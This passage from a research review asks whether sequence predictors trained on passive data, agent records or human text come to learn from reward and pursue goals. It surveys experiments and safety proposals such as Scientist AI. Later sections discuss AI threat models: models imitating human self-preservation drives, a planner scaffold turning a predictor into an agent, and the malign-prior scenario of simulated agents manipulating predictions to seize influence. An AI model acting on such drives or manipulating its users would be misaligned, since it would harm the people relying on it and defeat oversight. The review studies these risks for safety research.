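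*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the only one of these projects that measured reward. The researchers first trained a Decision Transformer to predict a Markov chain that jumps between 100 states with fixed random probabilities. They then trained all the model's weights on reward-labelled records of simulated robots walking and running. They compared several kinds of pre-training, using 20 random seeds for each of 12 data sets.

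| Warm-up | Average score after training on the robot records |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia text | 69.9 |
| Independent random states | 71.3 |
| Markov chain, each state depends on the last one | 73.6 |
| Markov chain, each state depends on the last five | 71.8 |

Independent random states produced about 60% of the gain from the best Markov chain (third row). These states contain no pattern to find, so the model did not need to learn anything useful about sequences to get this gain. Making the chain depend on more of its past did not help.

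A second experiment makes in-context learning even less likely as an explanation. The researchers gave a similar warm-up to conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of one state and action at a time and has no context to learn from. Its average score was 78.0 without a warm-up, 84.9 after a warm-up on random states and actions, and 83.7 after one on pure noise. The researchers suspect that the warm-up makes later optimisation smoother, and think useful features are unlikely to carry over. In both experiments, the knowledge of which actions earn reward came from the robot records.

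### Processes that improve without an agent

Some passive sequences do show improvement. Suppose the series 8, 4, 2 comes from gradient descent on the error function ½x², with a step size of one half. The slope at x is x, and each step subtracts half the slope, so x halves each time and approaches the minimum at 0. A model trained on such runs predicts 1, then 0.5, and so on. If someone carries out these predictions, the model appears to search for the minimum.

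Now suppose the minimum moves to 3 just after the third value, so that the error function becomes ½(x − 3)². Gradient descent would compute a slope of −1 at x = 2 and move to 2.5, then to 2.75. The model still predicts 1, because its context contains only values from before the change. This step increases the distance from the new minimum from one to two, and as the model keeps halving x, the distance grows towards three.

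Training on runs with many different targets does not solve this. With a step size of one half, each new value lies midway between the old value and the target, so a model could calculate from 8 and 4 that the target is 0, and could predict runs towards targets it had never seen. But it would be inferring where the source was heading, and its outputs would keep approaching that point after the target had moved.

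If the record also includes the slope at each point, the model can learn to predict the next point by subtracting half the slope from the current one. Given a slope of −1 at x = 2, it predicts 2.5. If it received a new slope after every prediction, it would converge to 3 without any change to its weights.

Even if the training runs record the slope, a model may not learn to use it unless the target varies between runs. If the target is always 0, the slope always equals the value, so "halve the value" and "subtract half the slope" predict the data equally well. A model that learned the first rule would ignore the slope when the target moved. This is another reason why a hidden task has to vary between sequences.

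Scores give less information than slopes. At x = 2, an error of 0.5 could mean the target is 1 or 3, so the model has to try another point to tell which. It will learn to use scores to choose its next point only if the process that generated the records did. A program that guesses at random and records every score would produce optimiser traces with no search strategy to copy, as would a record of random bandit pulls.

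Optimiser traces that include both scores and the optimiser's responses to them are much closer to learning histories. OptFormer, a 2022 transformer from Google researchers, learned from records of hyperparameter tuning, the search for settings that make a machine-learning model work well. The records list each setting that a tuning program tried and the resulting score. OptFormer learned to imitate several of these programs and to predict scores for untried settings, so users could also choose the proposed setting with the best predicted score.

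The Evolution Transformer (2024) learned in a similar way from evolutionary search programs, which shift each new batch of candidates towards the best earlier ones. A model that imitates these programs can improve its candidates on a new problem as scores come in. In effect, both systems are algorithm distillation with an optimisation program in place of the reinforcement learning agent. The programs' records contain selection by score, even though the programs may not look much like agents.

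DNA data don't record that selection, since they omit most of the variants that failed. The training set for *Panda* has the same gap. An evolutionary program produced it by testing candidate systems and rejecting those that weren't chaotic, but the forecaster was trained only on the motion of the systems that remained. In both cases, selection determined which sequences existed, but the model had no record of candidates, scores and responses from which to learn how to select.

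### The missing test of reward

A direct test would train a model only on passive dynamics, freeze it, and let it act in an unfamiliar task with its own actions and rewards in the context. None of these studies ran the full test, and they omit different parts of it.

| Work | Training after the passive data | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Breslow and colleagues, DNA | None | Correct answers under new bit rules |
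| Lai and colleagues, chaotic systems | None | Forecast error |
| von Oswald and colleagues, simple dynamics | None in the main tests | Error in prediction and regression |
| Zhang and colleagues, cellular automata | New input and output layers | Speed on puzzles and accuracy on human chess moves |
| Lee, Han and colleagues, neural cellular automata | All weights, on text, mathematics or code | Loss, training speed and problem solving |
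| *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Markov chains and noise | All weights, on records with rewards | Reward |

ICR-RL probably reports the closest result, but the program around its frozen table predictor chose the actions and selected for reward.

Without a direct test, we can still work out how simple predictors would behave. In the bandit whose arms give a reward 80% and 20% of the time, four symbols can stand for the two arms, a reward and no reward. Passive training gives none of these symbols a special meaning. Suppose the model predicts each arm in proportion to how often it has appeared so far, counting one imaginary pull of each at the start. An arm that happens to be pulled more often early on is then more likely to be pulled again, and the share of pulls on the better arm is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. Over many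 runs, the average reward is 0.5 per pull, the same as for random play.

The result could be different if the prompt began with examples of a strategy. Four cases are enough to describe the rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. A model would follow that rule, and earn the same 0.68 per pull, if it found the example that matched its last arm and result and copied the arm that came next. A model trained on automata might manage this, because the heads that Lee's group found after such training match earlier parts of a sequence in roughly this way. Its choices would then respond to reward although nothing in its training did, but the strategy would have come from the person who wrote the examples.

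## Language models trained on human text

Large language models predict the next item in a sequence, and some of them get better at a new task when their earlier attempts and scores stay in the prompt. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, so this improvement can't show whether prediction alone produces in-context reinforcement learning when the data contains no agents.

### What the text contains

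Much of this text records people trying to achieve something. For example, a programmer describes a crash on a forum, tries a suggested fix, reports the new error message and tries something else. These posts contain actions, feedback, and later actions that depend on the feedback. The cause of the crash is a hidden task that differs between discussions. Game logs list moves and results, worked corrections show a wrong answer next to a better one, and a program's revision history often includes notes on what each change fixed. These are partial learning histories, because they omit many failures and seldom follow one person from novice to expert, but there are many of them.

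The training text also includes explanations of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithms behind in-context learning as extracted from this text. The researchers also thought that a prompt about choosing advertisements might help a model play a bandit, because websites commonly use bandit algorithms to recommend content.

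Training a model only to predict text produces a base model. Most developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings or on rewards for solving problems, which produces a post-trained model. Only results on base models are evidence of what prediction alone can do. Some papers, however, use "base" for whatever model they started from, even a post-trained one.

### A learning signal in Llama

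*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports the best candidate for a result about prediction alone. The paper tests Llama 3 70B on a game with two moves per episode. On the first move, going left leads to an apple and going right leads to an orange, and neither earns points. The second move, again left or right, earns points and ends the episode. To play well, the model has to credit the first move with points that arrive only after the second.

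Q-learning does this with the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between an action's estimated value and a new estimate made one step later:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are the Q-target, as in ICR-RL. Suppose a learner values going left at 4, then reaches the apple, where it values its best move at 9. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1:

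δ = 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91

new value of going left = 4 + 0.1 × 4.91 = 4.49

The value of going left rises even though that move earned no immediate reward. A short-sighted learner, with γ = 0, would learn only that the first move is worth nothing.

In 100 runs of 30 episodes, Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best policy, while an 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Q-learning also fit Llama's choices better (negative log-likelihood 2,729) than short-sighted learning (2,864) or a rule that repeats frequent actions (5,745).

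The researchers helped Llama by choosing its moves at random in the first seven episodes, so it did not have to explore by itself at the start. Their prompt also described the player as an optimal reinforcement learning agent whose goal was to get as many points as possible. For a pure predictor, this description may work like the requested return in a Decision Transformer, by making good moves the likely continuation.

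Demircan and colleagues examined Llama's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. To test whether the model used this feature, they switched it off. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature in that layer with the weakest correlation did not make Llama's choices look less like Q-learning.

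In another experiment, which resembled algorithm distillation, Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents from records of them navigating a grid of 25 squares. Its predictions were better with the true rewards than when the same moves came with random rewards, so it was using the rewards and not just the pattern of moves. Switching off four features that tracked the temporal-difference error made its predictions clearly worse.

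The last experiment had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 words, each linked to four others, and predicted the next word. A feature in Llama again tracked a temporal-difference error, this time in estimates of which words would come up later. Switching off the feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible is 25%. A random walk has no agent, so a model can apparently use this kind of signal for ordinary prediction. Finding the signal in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model pursues reward.

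### Using scores or just trying again

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) studied longer tasks with post-trained models. After each attempt, they added the answer and a numerical reward to the prompt and asked the model to try again. In the main version, they alternated between asking for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and asking for the best answer the model could build from the highest-scoring ones.

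One task was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 scored attempts. It solved 49% when it sampled answers separately and a correct checker picked the best one. It solved 47% with Self-Refine and 44% with Reflexion, two methods that give the model written criticism instead of scores. In ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini eventually did about 20% better with scored attempts than with the other methods. The gain over Self-Refine was smaller on a mathematics competition, where Qwen3-32B solved 47% of problems with scored attempts, 43% with Self-Refine and 23% unaided.

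Song and colleagues also tested whether the scores mattered. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and also when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. A model that saw its earlier attempts and had to answer differently, but received no scores, did significantly worse than the full method, so trying different answers doesn't explain the whole gain.

In the Game of 24, however, GPT-4.1 also supplied the scores, by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24. These scores contained no outside information, so the model may have gained mainly from checking its own work. In a better test, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. It received a score after each attempt, and its abstracts overlapped more and more with the real ones over 200 attempts, while Reflexion and picking the best of many separate answers levelled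 off early.

The reward-flipping experiments of Kwon and colleagues suggest the opposite, since false scores barely reduced their models' improvement. Flipping is a stricter control than setting rewards to zero, because the scores still vary but the wrong attempts now get the high ones. To see how the models used their records, they measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a program from its prompt. Without any record, 16.3% of its answers happened to match one of ten earlier attempts. When the prompt included the attempts but no scores, 34.3% matched.

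True scores made the model slightly more likely to repeat its best attempt and slightly less likely to repeat its worst, as reinforcement learning would. But the largest effect of a score on an attempt's probability was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt at all. Order mattered much more than scores. When the best attempt was moved to the end of the record, the model repeated it 13.2% of the time, up from 3.0%. Marking every attempt as a failure hardly reduced copying, and neither did telling the model to try something different. This is roughly what one would expect from a text predictor, since documents often contain repetition.

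The two groups used different models and prompts and mostly different tasks, and Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models. Both results could hold if stronger models make more use of scores. Current evidence supports some learning from reward in post-trained models.

### Poor exploration

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits, mainly one with five arms, where the best arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of the 500-pull runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 soon stopped choosing the best arm and never returned to it.

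Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. The model was GPT-4, and the prompt included a hint that exploration was worthwhile, an instruction to reason step by step, and each arm's average reward in place of the list of past pulls. GPT-4 failed with the same prompt when the averages were left out. It therefore depended on an outside summary of its experience, which is easy to produce for five arms but much harder in a large environment.

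More recent models still have related problems. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs of 50 questions, all three models tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and stay with it, and often it was the worse one. The helpers are so similar that choosing the worse one loses only about five correct answers per run, but by settling early the models also gave up the chance to learn which was better.

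*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) removed chance from the rewards. Its three arms always gave 75, 50 and 25 points, so trying each once was enough to find the best. Regret was scored from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as UCB, with a regret of around 0.15. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse.

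When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the game, and in one story OLMo chose the worst arm every time. Gemini was much less affected by these names, with a regret of at most 0.27. But its regret was 0.56 when the game was about recommending clothes and the names suggested the wrong choice.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which does not change which arm is best. Qwen and OLMo explored much more when the rewards were negative. The researchers attribute both effects to associations learned from text, where "highest" usually means best and a negative score usually means something went wrong. An algorithm such as UCB ignores an arm's name, but the name can help a language model predict text. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

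Some language models explore well, however. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models were free to explore three environments for 100 steps without a task. Claude Opus 4.5 found an average of 89.5% of what there was to find, compared with about half for GPT-4.1. Exploring first raised Claude's later success rate by 8.6 percentage points. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may explore better.

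### Training across episodes

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model for succeeding at a single attempt, so exploring to help a later attempt earns no reward. This training can even make exploration worse. In *Look Before You Leap*, it reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Researchers have therefore started training language models on several episodes of the same task, as RL² did with small networks.

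Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Frozen Lake, a grid game with hidden holes and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Their data came from a conventional agent learning 250 maps, but they shuffled the episodes so the data showed no steady improvement. The model learned to estimate the value of each action from Q-targets. On new maps, it reached the goal in about 10% of early episodes, and its success rate then rose roughly tenfold.

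Part of that rise came from the test procedure. The test began with forced random moves and phased them out over 20 episodes, so the results would have improved somewhat even if the model had learned nothing from its context. A test in which the map changed after episode 30 is more convincing, because by then the model was choosing all its own moves. Its success rate dropped after the change and then recovered almost completely.

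Rentschler and Roberts did not report how well Llama played before this training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. The trained model also explored poorly. It usually avoided holes, but often walked in loops without searching the whole map. The Q-targets counted rewards only up to the end of each episode, so training did not reward exploration that would help in later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggested counting rewards from future episodes as well.

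ORBIT, the method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, does this by rewarding the model for how many times it succeeds in three episodes of the same task. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then froze the weights and tested the models on two new games, solving a maze and finding the hidden code in Mastermind. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded in its third episode.

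| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Reward for one episode at a time | 45% | 21% |
| Reward across three episodes (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

Single-episode training accounts for most of the gain in the maze, but it made the model worse in Mastermind, where only training across episodes helped. The ORBIT model kept improving from one episode to the next in both games, which a better fixed strategy would not explain. After failing the first maze episode, it visited an average of 4.69 new squares in the second, compared with 1.64 before training. Single-episode training also raised this number, to 4.11, so it does not always reduce exploration.

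*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) also reports gains from this kind of training, with improvements over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11% on a box-pushing puzzle, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a shopping task. An alternative is to train the model to imitate a good explorer. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models played bandits better after training on the choices of an algorithm such as UCB. Reinforcement learning also improved their play, and its gains carried over more reliably to new types of bandit.

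### Base models and post-trained models

Nearly all of these experiments started from post-trained models:

| Work | Models | Training before the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Text prediction only, by the researchers' description |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat | Post-trained |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and others | Post-trained |
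| Kwon and colleagues | Six small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini | Post-trained |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Post-trained |
| Austin and colleagues | OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Post-trained |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Post-trained, then trained on Frozen Lake |
| *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* | Qwen3, three sizes | Post-trained, then trained across episodes |

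Even the first row is not quite certain. Demircan and colleagues describe their model as trained only to predict the next token, but they do not specify whether they used the base or the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B. If they used the base version, their result shows that training to predict human text can produce at least simple learning from reward, given some random exploration and a prompt to play well.

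We can't infer much about base models from the failures of post-trained models either. Single-episode reinforcement learning reduced exploration in one experiment and increased it in another, so a post-trained model that explores badly may have lost an ability its base model had, or the base model may have lacked it too.

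## What the evidence says about predicting goal pursuit

Forecasting from training data whether a predictor will pursue goals requires assumptions about how the model generalises and how people use it, which the data can't guarantee. This applies both to the forecast that a predictor trained on records of agents will pursue goals and to the forecast that one trained on data without agents won't. Goal pursuit here means behaviour that keeps bringing about one kind of outcome and changes its means when circumstances change, so rising reward on a single task isn't enough to show it.

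### When the data contain agents

The forecast that training on agents leads to goal pursuit has four premises:

1. The model reproduces behaviour that responds to reward.
2. It does so on tasks unlike those in its training data.
3. It receives the consequences of its own actions.
4. It holds one goal across contexts, and does not merely act out whichever agent the context suggests.

There is good evidence for reward-responsive behaviour when the training data are learning histories or imitate them, but poor evidence when the data show only experts that have already finished learning. Knowing only that a model was trained on data from agents is therefore not enough to predict whether it will respond to reward.

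Readers of the algorithm distillation paper disagreed about what it proved. Some took it as evidence that generative models can contain agents, and one called it a proof of concept for a powerful inner optimiser. Another concluded only that a model trained to imitate agents can learn to behave like one, which is no evidence that a model trained to predict something else will suddenly develop an agent inside. This narrower reading fits the experiments better, because the models learned to copy learners after being trained to do so.

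Evidence for transfer to tasks unlike those in training is much weaker. Most test tasks were so similar to the training tasks that a simple rule might solve them, and the two versions of *Vintix* had mixed results on new tasks.

The people who run a model determine whether it receives the consequences of its actions. The 2022 essay *Simulators* points out that a language model never influences its own prompts while it learns to predict text. People decide later to sample from its predictions and add the samples to the prompt. If they clear the context after every answer, a model that could learn by trial and error has no chance to.

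Feedback alone doesn't remove self-delusion or the incoherence seen in the three-card game. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately leave such errors in place, so that a powerful model misjudges what it can control. This protection would be fragile, because retraining a model on its own actions reduces both errors.

The premise about holding one goal is the hardest to support. *Simulators* distinguishes the network, which it calls a simulator, from the characters and processes that the network's predictions describe. The same network would continue a story about a villain or one about the villain's enemy just as readily. The essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". It also proposes that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of skill up to the limit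 of its own ability.

A variant of the two-armed bandit shows how the context can determine which goal a model pursues. Suppose half of the training records come from learners that stay after a win and switch after a loss, while the other half come from learners that do the opposite and so favour the worse arm. A model trained on both gives each kind equal probability at first, so its response to its first result is random. That response fits only one kind of learner, and the model copies that kind from then on. It earns 0.68 per pull in half of its runs and 0.32 in the other half. A user could choose which kind the model copies by starting the context with two suitable pulls.

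In algorithm distillation, all the source algorithms were increasing reward. A distilled model may therefore appear to have one lasting goal only because its data contained one kind of agent. Human text contains many kinds of agents with conflicting aims.

A model that acts out an agent can still be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a model of human text can imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that a prompt may evoke these drives without mentioning them. If the model keeps up a role for the whole of a long task, the role could have the same effects during that task as a permanent goal.

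Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a good imitator of people should also share their limits. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation. This argument is reasonable for accurate imitation of one person, but less reassuring for a model that has learned from almost everyone's writing and runs as many fast copies with software tools, the case *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* addresses.

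### When the data contain no agents

The forecast that a model will not pursue goals holds only if its training data contains no processes that respond to reward, nobody later trains it for reward, and nobody uses it with outcome conditioning or a planner.

Data that look agent-free may include optimal-action labels or optimiser traces, so checking the data can be difficult. If the data contain neither, the weighted-average argument and the experiments with random play give good reason to expect that the model will ignore reward. For physical and biological sequences, the support for this expectation is mainly theoretical.

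The ban on later reward training matters because such training can create lasting preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents on another object. They tested each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

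Each agent chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, even though training had not determined how it should choose. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did.

Values from the first stage also persisted through the second. To explain this, Brown and Young modelled an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises these until the rewarded object reaches a fixed level. In their formula, the values w change to

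w + ((L − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²) φ

where φ lists the rewarded object's features and L is the fixed level. This is a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn and none is confused with another.

Suppose L is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the next stage rewards a black cross, that object already has a value of 2 from its shape, so black and cross gain only 1 each. The final values are 3 for cross, 2 for red and 1 for black. The agent would prefer a red ring to a black ring by odds of about 2.7 to 1, although its latest training rewarded black and never red.

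In the real agents, too, old values persisted, shared features became stronger, and new features gained less value than they would have alone. The full model also predicted choices better than a version that considered only the last stage. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it did nearly as well. Forecasting a reward-trained model's goals therefore requires knowing its whole training history.

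Reward training thus adds a preference that operates without a request, which prediction alone need not produce. The retrained tic-tac-toe model also had such a preference. But the maze agents all had the same design and learning algorithm, with one random seed each, and none began as a sequence predictor. How strongly early goals persist in large language models remains uncertain.

### Why a world model is not a goal

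*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that general agents contain a model of their environment, not that a predictor with a good model is close to being an agent. The agent in the proof receives goals as input, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth n is the largest number of steps in a goal. The failure rate δ means that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

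Such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ is the reconstructed probability, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51 determines the probability to within 0.1. At depth 201, the error is at most 0.05. Even an agent with half the best possible success rate gives an error of at most 0.14 at depth 51.

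The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, one way might require an action to work more than five times in ten, and the other might require it to work five times or fewer. A competent agent chooses the more likely way, so each choice gives some information about the probability that the action works, and many such choices narrow that probability down.

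The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything and that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules and no dead ends. It also assumes that the agent pursues goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

The converse does not follow, since a system can have a world model without being a general agent. Planning combines a world model with a goal to produce a policy. The world model alone does not determine whether the system seeks an outcome, avoids it or ignores it. The predictor of random bandit pulls, for example, infers which arm is better but does not favour it.

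The experiment by Richens and colleagues also separates knowledge from goals, because the agent learned from random data and the experimenters supplied its goals. They trained the agent on trajectories from a random policy in a world with 20 states and five actions. As the trajectories got longer, the agent could handle longer goals, and the world model they recovered from its choices became more accurate. They note that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

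This separation also makes the agent-free forecast fragile. An accurate world model can support competent behaviour for any well-defined objective, so a better predictor gives a more capable agent once somebody adds a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a program could easily do this by repeatedly querying the predictor for what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the resulting observations.

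### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose building advanced AI around a predictor without goals, which they call Scientist AI. In their account, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained with the ordinary log-likelihood loss has no such preference, but it would have one if the loss artificially gave one class twice the weight.

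*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) places two main requirements on training, one of which is consequence-invariance. The predictor must learn from a fixed data set, and the effects of its published predictions must not influence its training. This also means developers may not choose between saved versions of the model based on how those versions performed in use.

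The other requirement is that the data record people's statements as things they said, without assuming they are true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor would assess separately whether the product is safe. The aim is for the model to treat expressions of goals as facts to explain, not behaviour to copy.

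Algorithm distillation shows why consequence-invariance would not be enough to prevent goal pursuit. Its loss depends only on finished records, not on the results of the model's own actions, yet the model learns to act for reward because it imitates agents that were learning to do so. The safety of Bengio and colleagues' proposal therefore depends heavily on how it represents data. They specify what converting data into that representation must achieve but have not provided a finished procedure for it.

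They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They sort possible predictors into bands with similar loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. The bound depends on the case for a small C, which could fail if ordinary training happened to favour an inner optimiser.

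Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail could make customers withdraw their money, while a reassuring forecast could keep them calm, so either forecast could come true. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to a surrounding program, the scaffold, which must follow explicit and audited rules.

The scaffold also supplies any agency the system needs. For example, it might propose installing a software update. The predictor then estimates the chance of harm, and a guardrail blocks the update if that chance is too high. The safety bound covers misalignment that arises inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of it. The proposal therefore supports the agent-free forecast only for the predictor, and only if the proposal's assumptions hold.

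### Agents among the hypotheses

A predictor may need to model agents even if its data seem to contain none. For example, a log of room temperatures may show the effects of someone opening windows. A model could predict the log better by inferring that person's habits, though it would still only be continuing the log.

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a stranger possibility involving the universal prior, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and the predictor discards programs that contradict the data. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expects that "a lot of the programs will contain agents with preferences".

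Suppose the data come from a camera and people use the predictions for important decisions. Intelligent beings in one of the simulated universes might guess that the predictor exists and produce outputs that match the camera's record. Their program would keep its weight as long as its predictions were correct. At a crucial moment, the beings could change the output to influence the people relying on it, and the prediction would then serve a goal that no process in the data had.

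Cohen and Hutter object that this explanation is unnecessarily long. The beings must select our world from the many worlds worth influencing, and a program could make the same selection without simulating them. If leaving them out saved 20 bits, the shorter program would have about a million times as much weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a related argument and adds that a network with limited computing power would predict less accurately if it also had to plan a takeover.

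No program can compute the universal prior, so the beings could not use or simulate it exactly, as *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* notes. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic partly accepts the argument. The sceptic had thought that if a sound reasoner took such interference seriously, people should too, so the interference would not really be an attack.

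According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument could be correct for the advanced systems people will build, but he does not think this is likely. The experiments with networks trained on passive data did not test for anything of this kind. The argument is a reason not to treat agent-free data as proof of safety, but it is only weak evidence that a real network will pursue goals.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss a more ordinary route to goal pursuit, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky. An accurate predictor must decide what to compute, so it might contain a part that seeks accuracy and tries to control the world to get it. They reply that this part would only ever have seen its choices affect the computation, which ends with the prediction, so it would have little reason to model effects beyond that. The optimisation that researchers have found inside small transformers is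 similarly limited, because it only fits observations already in the context.

### Forecasts by data and use

The table combines the type of training data with the way people use the model. "Strong" means theory and several experiments agree. "Moderate" means a few experiments or a closely related case support the forecast, and "weak" means the forecast is mostly inference. The forecasts concern pursuit of reward or of a requested outcome, because there is much less evidence about goals that last across contexts.

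| Training data | Sample actions and return their results to the context | Ask for a good outcome or add a planner | Train further for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | Ignores reward, unless the prompt shows a strategy to copy. **Weak** | Seeks reward if a program supplies the actions and values. **Weak**; ICR-RL is the closest case | Seeks reward. **Moderate** |
| Random behaviour with rewards | Acts at random. **Strong** | Seeks the requested outcome if the data cover it. **Strong** in small tasks, weaker in large ones | Seeks reward even without a request. **Moderate** |
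| Fixed experts | Copies the experts and improves little on new tasks. **Strong** | Does better where the records include good alternatives. **Moderate** | Seeks reward, but may explore poorly. **Weak** |
| Learning histories | Improves by trial and error. **Strong** for similar tasks, **weak** for very different ones | Improves in the same way, with some gain on hard tasks. **Moderate** | Seeks reward more effectively. **Weak** |
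| Human text | Acts out the agent that the context suggests, with some learning from reward. **Moderate** | Pursues the goal that the prompt or program states. **Moderate** | Gets better at trial and error if training spans several episodes. **Strong**. May keep preferences from earlier stages. **Weak** |
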